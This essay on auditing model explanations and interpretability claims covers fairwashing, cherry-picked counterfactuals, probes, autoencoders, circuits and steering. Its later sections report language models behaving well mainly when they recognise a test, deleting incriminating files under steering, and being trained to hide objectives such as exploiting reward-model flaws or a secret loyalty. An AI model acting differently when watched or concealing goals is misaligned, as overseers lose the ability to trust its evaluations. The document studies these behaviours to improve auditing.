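An auditor can find a missing table by comparing documents, but she can't use this method to tell whether a published example is typical of the model, because the examples the developer passed over don't appear in any version of the report. Researchers have studied this problem most precisely for post-hoc explanations of single decisions, such as a bank's account of why its model refused a loan. The models in these studies are small enough that researchers can generate many explanations of the same decision and compare the one a bank reported with the others it could have reported.

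Much of this research concerns fairwashing. In a study of insurance pricing, Huang and Hooker found that a model's explanations can look neutral while its decisions stay biased. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc explanations can't certify fair reasoning unless the auditor adds causal assumptions about the data. An explanation that shows no bias is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair, and weaker still if the company chose it for that reason.

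### What counts as cherry-picking

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's details that would have reversed the model's decision. There are usually many such changes. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) begins with a fictional lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds, so the explanation was true. But the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The lender had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, and by that standard he should have told her about gender.

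To define cherry-picking, Hinns and colleagues take the set of all explanations that the company's models and methods produce for one applicant. They rank the set by the company's criterion, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The company cherry-picks if it reports an explanation e for which

rank(e) > 1

Motive plays no part in this definition. A company that reports its second-best explanation because of a software bug has cherry-picked too.

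A worked example shows how much depends on the criterion. The applicant is a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model refuses her, but it would accept any of five altered versions of her:

| Explanation | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | €28,000 | Man | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
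| e₂ | €30,000 | Woman | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e₃ | €26,000 | Woman | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e₄ | €35,000 | Man | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e₅ | €30,000 | Man | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the bank's criterion is the fewest changes, it must report e₁ and reveal that gender matters. Only e₂ and e₃ leave gender alone, and reporting either would be cherry-picking. However, the bank can look at all five explanations before it tells anyone what its criterion was. Suppose it claims to prefer the explanation closest to the applicant. It rescales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the applicant and her five altered versions, counts a change of gender or employment as 1, and takes the straight-line distance:

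e₁: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

e₃: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Now e₃ ranks first, and the bank appears to have followed its own rule. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. The company withholds the criterion it used and discloses a different, reasonable-looking one that favours its choice. An auditor can't easily object to distance, because it is a standard criterion.

She can see that e₃ wins only narrowly. If the bank had added up the rescaled changes instead, e₁ and e₃ would have tied at 1.3. An auditor who suspects that a company chose its criterion afterwards can try several equally reasonable criteria in this way. If the reported explanation comes first under only one of them, she should ask for evidence of when the company adopted that criterion.

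### What an auditor can detect at each level of access

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full procedural access, the company gives the auditor its models, method, stated criterion, code and random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so running the program again with the same seed gives the same output.

The test of this level used Adult, a public dataset of census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A program called DiCE ran with ten different seeds to generate up to ten candidate explanations per person. The simulated company secretly avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status.

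When the company claimed to report the closest explanation, an auditor who reran the procedure on the first 10 people could find reported explanations that were not the closest. When it claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes, she found no discrepancy in the first 10 cases. If she had checked 100, she would have found 8 in which the reported explanation changed more features than necessary.

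The two criteria perform so differently because counting changed features often produces ties, while distances rarely tie. The count is a small whole number, so several candidates often share first place, and the company can usually find one among them that doesn't mention sex or marital status. An auditor should therefore be wary of a criterion that produces many ties, and should at least make the company state how it breaks them.

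Under partial procedural access, the company may share its code but not its seeds, or keep the model private, so the auditor can't regenerate the reported explanations exactly. She has to judge instead whether their quality looks normal. Explanations from a restricted search can score better than those from an unrestricted search, even though the company has discarded some of the best candidates. Hinns and colleagues compared 200 runs, half of them restricted to non-sensitive features, and averaged each over 500 people. They paired every restricted run with an unrestricted run that used the same seeds. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run scored better because its explanations needed fewer changes on average.

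The restricted run can score better because the DiCE method used stops at the first explanation that works, and a narrower search can keep it from making pointless changes, which gives a tidier explanation. In the other 75 pairs the restricted run did not score better, so restriction does have some visible effect on the averages. But an auditor normally sees only one run from the company, and changing the seed alone can change the score as much as cherry-picking does. Switching to a different DiCE method changes it even more.

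At the lowest level of access, the auditor has only the explanations. Hinns and colleagues prove that she cannot detect cherry-picking in this case if she can assume nothing about the models, the methods or the criterion. If every conceivable model and method is admissible, any explanation could come from some combination of them. To rule out cherry-picking, the auditor would have to show that no admissible explanation ranks above the reported one, and no finite procedure can establish that in general.

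The proof depends mainly on this assumption. A real bank has one deployed model and a handful of explanation methods, and computers store numbers with limited precision, so the set of possible explanations is finite, though usually enormous. An auditor can show cherry-picking by finding a single better explanation, but she may have to check the whole set to rule it out.

Even a little knowledge of the model can help. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear scorecard, which adds up points for each feature. A group of customers pool their explanations and find that earning more than 50,000 gets women accepted and men refused. A scorecard weights income the same for everybody, so it can't produce that pattern, and the customers have shown that the bank's account of its procedure is false.

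Customers who pool their explanations will seldom have enough data to test them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much they would need. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule and a region of similar cases where the rule should hold, for example "applicants on temporary contracts who earn less than €30,000 get refused". To test the rule, an auditor needs other applicants who fall inside the region. If each region covers a share λ of all applicants, the number of decisions she needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. If each region covers one applicant in a thousand, a pool of 10,000 decisions contains only about ten applicants to test each explanation.

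The region an explanation covers shrinks quickly as a model takes in more features. In an artificial example that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse, a linear rule that is wrong for less than a sixth of its region can cover at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. For 20 features that is about one case in 1.2 billion, and no bank has that many customers. They chose the example to be hard and accept that broad rules about a few features can still be checked. They also consider passing such a check necessary for trust but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the model's decisions and still mislead. They conclude that customers can't guarantee an explanation's accuracy even by working together, and that somebody with access to the model has to do it. This seems right for most models in commercial use.

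### How many cases to check

The results from the first 10 and the first 100 people suggest a simple question about sample size. Suppose that a share q of all cases would expose the company's choice if the auditor looked at them. The chance that n random cases all miss is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q = 8%, an auditor who checks ten cases has a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of finding no hits. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs to check 36 cases, the smallest n for which 0.92ⁿ is below 0.05.

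| Share of cases that would expose the choice | Chance that 10 cases miss | Cases needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 19 |
| 8% | 43% | 36 |
| 4% | 66% | 74 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the cases at random and independently from all the decisions that matter. If the company proposes the cases, or learns in time which ones she will draw, the figures are meaningless. The calculation also assumes that she recognises an exposing case when she sees one. To do so, she has to follow the full procedure and regenerate the rival explanations, which takes little computation. With ten seeds per person, 36 cases take 360 runs of a program that anyone can download.

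The 8% estimate is the least reliable input. It comes from 100 people in one dataset, and its 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%, so the auditor might need between 19 and 74 cases. The share also depends on what the company is hiding and which criterion it claims to use. An auditor who doesn't know the share in advance should decide the largest share she is willing to miss and calculate the sample size from that. If she finds no departures from the stated criterion in 36 cases, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 8% of decisions would expose one, but not that the company chose the criterion before it saw the results.

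### Detectors for explanations that look too fair

Companies sometimes explain a whole model instead of one decision. They train a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate it, and show the auditor the simpler model. The usual check is fidelity, the share of cases where the two models agree. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) shows why this check isn't enough and proposes a better one.

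They start with an impossibility result, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. A bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 20 percentage points. An honest imitation approves 90% of the applicants whom the model approved and 10% of those whom it refused, and these rates are the same for men and women. It then approves 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of men and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of women. The gap has shrunk to 16 points, though nobody tried to hide anything. When the error rates are equal across groups, the imitation understates the gap by

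gap × (1 + F − T)

where T is the share of approvals that it reproduces and F is the share of refusals that it turns into approvals. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, that is 20 × 0.2 = 4 points. The amount is zero only if the model is fair or the imitation is perfect.

Shamsabadi and colleagues describe this as proof that nobody can eliminate fairwashing. They count accidental cases as fairwashing, so the result is less bleak than it sounds, but it does mean an auditor can't treat every understated gap as fraud.

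Their detector looks for errors that differ between groups. Suppose that another bank with the same approval rates submits an imitation that approves exactly half of the men and half of the women. Compared with the bank's real decisions, the imitation reproduces 80% of men's approvals and 95% of women's, and it turns 5% of men's refusals into approvals but 20% of women's. Overall agreement is 86% in both groups, so a simple fidelity check would miss the problem. Comparing the separate error rates reveals it, because both kinds of error favor women. The detector summarizes such differences with a standard measure of how far two distributions diverge, and flags the imitation if the result exceeds a threshold. It needs customers' data, the decisions they received, and the ability to query the imitation, but no access to the bank's own model.

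In tests on three public datasets, the divergence rose as the imitation hid more of the gap. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, halving the apparent gap of a decision tree that imitated a random forest quadrupled the divergence. The more important test is against a company that knows about the detector. For one COMPAS model with a real gap of 21.4 points, such a company could present an imitation with no gap when the detector's threshold was 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest imitation that could pass had a gap of 10.7 points.

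Shamsabadi and colleagues call the detector robust based on such results, which is generous given that the company in this example could still hide half of the gap. A lower threshold would let the company hide less but would also flag more honest imitations whose errors happen to be uneven. The method also covers only one definition of fairness (equal approval rates) and only two groups at a time.

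When an explanation lists the features that mattered most, the auditor has no correct list to compare it with, so older tests change the inputs artificially to see whether the output changes. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents AXE, a method that tests the list against real cases. AXE uses only the listed features to find past applicants similar to the person whose decision is being explained, then predicts the model's decision from the decisions those applicants received. If the list contains what the model relies on, the prediction should usually be right.

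Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that discriminated by race or gender and were built to mislead common explanation methods. On a German credit dataset, an explanation that truthfully named the protected attribute predicted one model's decisions with 100% accuracy, compared with 68% for a decoy. AXE scored the truthful explanation above the decoys in all ten settings. Two older tests, taken together, failed in half of their attempts.

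The 100% success rate claimed for AXE rests on only ten settings, all built around one known kind of manipulation. AXE also measures how well a feature predicts the model's decision, which doesn't show whether the model uses that feature. If a model relies on ethnicity and postcode closely tracks ethnicity, an explanation that names only postcode could score nearly as well as the true one. AXE is best at exposing explanations that name irrelevant features.

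### When the company controls what the auditor sees

All these checks depend on the auditor examining the model that customers use. A company that builds a special interface for auditors can answer their queries with a different, fairer model. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who sees only this interface can't detect the substitution, as long as the answers meet the fairness standard. More queries don't help, because every answer comes from the substitute.

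The remedy is a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the public website where customers apply. The two sources will rarely match perfectly. An auditor's interface might record gender, for instance, while the website records only a name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore let the auditor guess gender from first names, using a rule that is right 94.2% of the time for French names. Even if the company is honest, wrong guesses alone would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor raises an alarm only if she finds clearly more.

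In one simulation, the real model fell far short of the fairness standard, and the company altered just enough answers to pass. The auditor detected this 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. A 30% chance of missing a substitution is too high for a single decisive audit, but a 70% chance of detection would deter a company that expects several audits.

The error rate of the guessing rule must come from an independent source such as a census. If the company supplies the rate, it can overstate how many mismatches to expect, so that those caused by its own manipulation look like noise. The method also fails if the company recognises the auditor on the public website and treats her differently from other visitors. Within those limits, an auditor could check explanations the same way, by collecting the letters that customers received and comparing them with the explanations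 the company produces for her.

A company can also pass an honest audit and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage it could do if it keeps its answers the same on every case that the auditor checked. They call N the number of decisions that the company would want to reverse in order to widen the gap between two groups, B the number of cases that the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. The company can then always increase the gap by at least

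(N − B) / s

if N is larger than B. Take 1,000 men, of whom the model approves 600, and 1,000 women, of whom it approves 400. The gap is 20 points. A company bent on widening it would approve the 400 refused men and refuse the 400 approved women, so N is 800. An auditor who checks 200 of exactly those cases leaves 600 free, and the gap can grow by 60 points, to 80. She would have to check all 800 to prevent any increase.

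This is a worst case because Verma and colleagues assume that the company can build a model that gives any answer to any applicant, and that nobody looks again after the audit. In experiments with real classifiers, they found much smaller changes. With simple linear models on the COMPAS data, the company could change very little once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. Large neural networks are closer to the worst case because they can memorise arbitrary answers. Verma and colleagues report from earlier work that, for these networks, no strategy an outside auditor could use to choose cases beats picking them at random. An auditor gains more from confirming that the deployed model is the one she tested, and from returning unannounced, than from choosing cases more cleverly.

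### Whether fixed procedures protect better than detection

Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should prioritise reproducible, standardised procedures over detection after the fact. They want companies to disclose every setting and seed, and to measure computing effort in search steps, since a time limit gives different results on different machines. For methods that involve chance, they suggest that companies declare a set of seeds beforehand or report averages over many seeds. Regulators in each field, such as banking, would agree on the methods and criteria.

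The evidence on cherry-picking supports using a fixed procedure. Detection worked well in one situation, when the auditor had the whole procedure and the criterion rarely produced ties, and a fixed procedure creates that situation deliberately. Language model developers could do the same with worked examples from a model's internals, for instance by printing a randomly drawn transcript from each group of findings.

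Detection may be easier than the partial-access tests suggest, because those tests looked only at general quality scores. An auditor could instead count how often the explanations mention the attribute she is worried about. Suppose she runs the company's code with her own seeds and finds that sex or marital status appears in 8% of explanations, but in none of a random 100 of the company's. If the company were reporting honestly, the chance of that would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 4,200. She could conclude that the company had left those attributes out, even though the number of changes per explanation looked normal.

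A company may have a good reason to exclude a feature from its explanations. A bank, for example, might reasonably leave sex out of its advice to rejected applicants because they can't act on it. If the bank declares this exclusion as part of its procedure, it isn't cherry-picking under the definition, and its explanations will be reproducible. But they will never reveal that the model discriminates by sex. A regulator who relies on fixed procedures therefore has to help write them, and should also require a separate account of everything the model depends on.

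Reproducing an explanation also reveals little about what the company did before it declared its procedure. Hinns and colleagues acknowledge that a company can try fifty configurations, keep the most flattering one and document it flawlessly. To prevent this, the company has to commit to the procedure before it sees any results, which is the purpose of registration.

A fixed procedure can create a new weakness. Once a company knows which method the auditor will use, it can adjust the model to look good under that method, and Rawal and colleagues' experiments show that this is practical. Huang and Hooker advise organisations to examine the model's actual outputs for defined groups of real customers. Unequal outcomes don't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in ways that legitimately matter to a lender. But a company can't improve the outcome figures by choosing a different explanation.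 It has to change its decisions or falsify its records, and an auditor can check the records against what customers received.

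## Testing claims about what is inside a language model

An auditor can use a laptop to generate competing explanations of a loan decision. But a language model has billions of weights, and every claim about its internals depends on an additional tool that the developer trained or set up, such as a probe, an autoencoder or a program that searches for circuits. Each of these tools can give a convincing result even when the claim is false. Researchers guard against this with controls, in which they run the same tool where the claim can't be true and check whether the result disappears. An auditor who can't rerun anything can still ask which controls the developer ran and what the results were.

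### "The model represents X"

A developer might report that a probe can predict with 95% accuracy, from activations alone, whether a model is being tested. This result supports the claim that the model represents being tested only if the probe detects that information in the activations instead of memorizing the answers.

A linear probe can memorize its training data when it has more weights to adjust than transcripts to fit. If each list of activations has 4,096 numbers, for example, the probe can almost always sort 500 training transcripts perfectly, even if somebody assigned the labels at random. A probe trained on random labels would do no better than chance on new transcripts. The developer should therefore report accuracy only on data that it kept out of training.

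Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't help much if the new transcripts closely resemble the old ones. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word got which label. They subtract the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. An auditor could randomly label each of a developer's test scenarios "test" or "not a test" and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If it reaches 90% accuracy on new transcripts from the same scenarios, the developer's reported 95% accuracy is mostly evidence that the probe can tell the scenarios apart.

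A control task won't expose a probe that detects a real property of the activations other than the one claimed. Many researchers have trained probes to tell whether a model's answer is correct and concluded that the model represents correctness. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such probes detect a simpler property, how much probability the model gives to the answer. Correctness and probability usually go together because a competent model gives right answers more probability than wrong ones.

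To separate correctness from the model's preference, the researchers trained some probes on questions where the model favoured the correct answer and others on questions where it favoured a wrong one. Both groups were trained to identify the correct answer. The researchers then tested both on the same new questions against a simple baseline that uses only the answers' probabilities. In all twelve comparisons, across four models and three datasets, the first group beat the baseline and the second fell below it. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, ranked by probability, still picked out correct answers.

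Yu and colleagues studied question answering in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so their result doesn't show that probes for test recognition have the same flaw. But auditors should check any probe for it by running the probe on cases that separate the labelled concept from whatever the probe is most likely to be detecting instead. For test recognition, these could be real customer conversations that look artificial and tests assembled from real conversations. If the probe responds to how artificial a conversation looks rather than to whether it is a test, the developer has mislabelled the probe.

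### "This feature means X"

Developers often have a language model write the descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features. They then score each description by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. A high score means the description fits the feature. But a developer that reports a feature for deception is also claiming that the model being studied learned the feature and that the autoencoder would find it again.

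In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested automated interpretability scores on networks that had learned nothing. They took the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on both versions and scored 100 features from each. In the largest model, the random network's features scored about as well as the trained network's. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word. Scores fell close to chance, which shows that the method does not give every feature a high score.

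A feature's score may depend largely on the input text. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and earns a high score, whether or not the network has learned anything about days. The range of words that activate a feature did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models this range widened in later layers, while in random models features stayed tied to one or a few words. An auditor can therefore ask how many different words activate a reported feature.

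In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. In their more realistic setting, where some features were far rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models, keeping an essential part of each autoencoder frozen at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's output, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

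Both studies show that a good score is very easy to get, so a developer that quotes one should print the random baseline's score beside it. Neither study shows that any particular feature is meaningless.

Which features an autoencoder finds can also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds, then matched each feature in one to its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one autoencoder,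 including some with excellent descriptions.

Later work makes this less alarming. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features turned up either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. Together they covered roughly the same region of activation space in each run, so the runs seem to divide up that region in different ways.

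An auditor can therefore ask about the stability of individual features. If a safety argument relies on a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", the developer should retrain the autoencoder with, say, ten random seeds and report how many of the resulting autoencoders contain a matching feature. Korznikov and colleagues needed about twelve hours on one graphics processor per autoencoder for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, so this test would be expensive for a frontier model, but not prohibitively so for its developer. Features that matter for safety may be especially unstable, because concepts like covering up a crime are rare in ordinary text. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in GPT-2 were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Extending this pattern to larger models is only a guess, since GPT-2 is tiny by current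 standards.

### "This circuit does the task"

A feature describes one point in the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a circuit as an account of how several components work together across layers to produce a behaviour. Researchers usually find one by cutting connections inside the model and keeping those whose loss changes the output. If the remaining fragment does the task alone, they call it the circuit for that task. Calling it "the" circuit implies that the model has no other way to reach the same answer, and that claim needs the most checking.

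Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to test every possibility. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 fragments of the network that computed XOR perfectly. The fragments had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each of what their neurons compute, making about 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. None of the networks they trained this way had exactly one explanation.

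These are toy networks, and training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common ones, but each worked about as well on the other words. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. A researcher who only compared the diagrams might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by separate methods.

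Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two separate rules, to check that their tests could find a real difference, and the tests did distinguish the rules. This result makes it more credible that the copying circuits look different but seem to do the same computation, as they concluded. They did not look for differences at finer levels, such as features inside a component.

They also found that a circuit's apparent accuracy depends heavily on the scoring method. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. An auditor should ask which method the developer used, how many times it repeated the search, and whether the circuit works on inputs it wasn't extracted from. If a developer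 claims that a model can refuse a request only through one circuit, the developer should also disable that circuit and show that the refusals stop.

### "X causes the behaviour"

Steering can support the strongest of these claims, and it gives the researcher the most freedom because she chooses the direction, layer, strength and test. For the claim to hold, changing X must change the behaviour, an equally disruptive change to something else must not change it, and the model must otherwise work normally.

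Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, shows what a careful test looks like. The method takes pairs of answers, one that displays a behaviour such as flattery and one that doesn't, and averages the difference in activations:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

It then adds αv to the activations while the model runs, where α sets the strength. Raj applied this to seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He chose the layer and strength on one set of data, then measured the effect on another without changing them. The 109 settings shifted the models' preference towards the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, almost the same as on the data he had used to choose them.

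Raj compared these effects with three kinds of control. The first used random directions of the same length as v. The second repeated the whole method after randomly swapping the two answers in each pair. The third used random directions scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as v did. All three had average effects close to zero.

Random directions of equal length are the most common of these controls and the easiest to beat. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64 when d is 4,096. Adding a random direction therefore has little effect on the concept being tested, or on any other single concept. Swapped-pair directions can be too similar to the real one. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a preregistered audit of steering, ran 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B and found that a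 quarter of its swapped-pair directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. Random swapping rarely cancels the original direction completely, and rescaling the remainder to full length restores much of its effect.

A swapped-pair direction is as likely to point away from the target as towards it, so its effects can average to zero across many draws even if single draws have large effects. The developer should therefore report the spread of its control results as well as the average, and how closely each control direction resembles the real one. The main steering effect that Luo and colleagues tested did not pass all of their checks. A developer that chose its own controls after the test could easily have avoided that result.

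Settings can also have side effects. Raj allowed each setting to lower the model's scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a fixed number of points. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 did. Accuracy on mathematical word problems, which he had not protected, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Each check used only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the average suggests that a model can pass the developer's chosen ability tests and still be impaired.

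The behaviour may also change with the test. Raj let the models write freely and had another language model score the answers. Flattery rose and fell with steering as intended, but invented facts became more common whichever way he steered. If he had tested only one direction, he might have concluded that he had found a way to control hallucination, when any steering seems to have made it worse. Developers should therefore steer in both directions and measure the behaviour in the form that matters to users.

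### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering to check whether the model behaved well in safety tests only because it recognised them. The model had taken no misaligned action in 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. In more than 80 of them, however, it had remarked that the situation looked like a test. If that was why it behaved well, its perfect score was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

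Anthropic chose 14 directions that seemed related to this recognition. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real scenario. Researchers suppressed one direction at a time, at every token, and ran the scenarios again. They also tried two other sets of tests:

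| Test | Model says it is a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength as the ten selected ones. The model took no misaligned actions, and its remarks about testing fell by less than they did when the selected features were suppressed. Without any suppression, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

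Chance is an unlikely explanation for the largest effect. If suppression made no difference, each of the eight failures would have been equally likely in the normal and suppressed runs, so the probability of all eight occurring in the suppressed run would be (½)⁸, or 1 in 256. Anthropic tried 14 directions, so the probability of at least one such result would be at most 14 in 256, about 5%. Several other directions also produced failures, while the random features produced none. However, Anthropic adjusted the steering strength by hand to maximise visible effects, so it made more attempts than the 14 it reported.

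The control also matches the strength of only the ten autoencoder features, not the four prompt-pair directions, which Anthropic scaled differently. A random feature may also disturb the model less than a feature that is highly active in these scenarios. Raj's third control would correct for this by matching the disturbance to the output. Anthropic excluded garbled transcripts, but a model can write fluently and still reason badly. In one published example, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have damaged its reasoning. A few ordinary ability tests under the same suppression would have helped to show whether it did.

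Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would weaken both. It thought this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. In a separate analysis of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, natural variation in four of the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, so these features seem to have only a small influence on how the model acts.

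The experiment supports the limited conclusion that Sonnet 4.5's good conduct in these tests depended partly on recognising them, which is roughly what Anthropic concluded. It doesn't show that the model misbehaves 8–9% of the time in real use, because the scenarios are extreme and the figure comes from the most damaging of 14 directions. The financial crime result is the most reassuring of the three because the model seldom remarked that it was in a test, yet did nothing wrong with or without suppression.

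Among the later cards, the Claude Mythos Preview card has a section on such an experiment, while the Mythos 5.1 card has no heading for one and presents written readouts instead. Readouts can cover many more situations than the 14 directions did, but they don't compare the same prompts with and without the suspected cause, which is what made the 2025 result informative.

### Tests with a known answer

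Controls can show that a result is specific, but not how often a method overlooks something. To measure that, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

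The result supports deep access, but the losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the exercise can't show which of them mattered. It also tested only one planted fault, and researchers can't repeat it with the same teams once those teams know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations. They made 56 models, four for each behaviour, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with one set of tools at a time, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

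With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. On the easiest models they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with the stronger training against confession they lowered it by almost 4 points. One steering tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered success to 22.3% overall because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

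Internal tools helped in some cases. For one version of the model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs through conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. A tool that describes activations in words raised the count to 14, and two tools that need no internal access raised it to 15. In other cases, the autoencoder's output contained the right clue, but the investigator didn't use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, and a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might narrow it.

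These results also show the limits of validating a tool on one model with a planted behavior, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their written readouts. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% on models trained in the easiest way and 22.2% on those trained in the hardest, so a developer could make its tool look more than twice as good by testing it only on the easiest kind.

An auditor can turn this into a test of the developer's own method. The auditor or a contractor plants faults in some copies of the developer's model and leaves others clean. The developer's team investigates all the copies without knowing which are which, using the same tools and time it uses before a release. The share of planted faults the team misses estimates the method's miss rate, and the clean copies give the false-alarm rate. *AuditBench* can't provide a false-alarm rate in this way because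 all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour.

The miss rate tells a reader how much comfort to take when a developer reports finding nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden fault, and the method finds such faults with probability s and never raises false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is

0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9)

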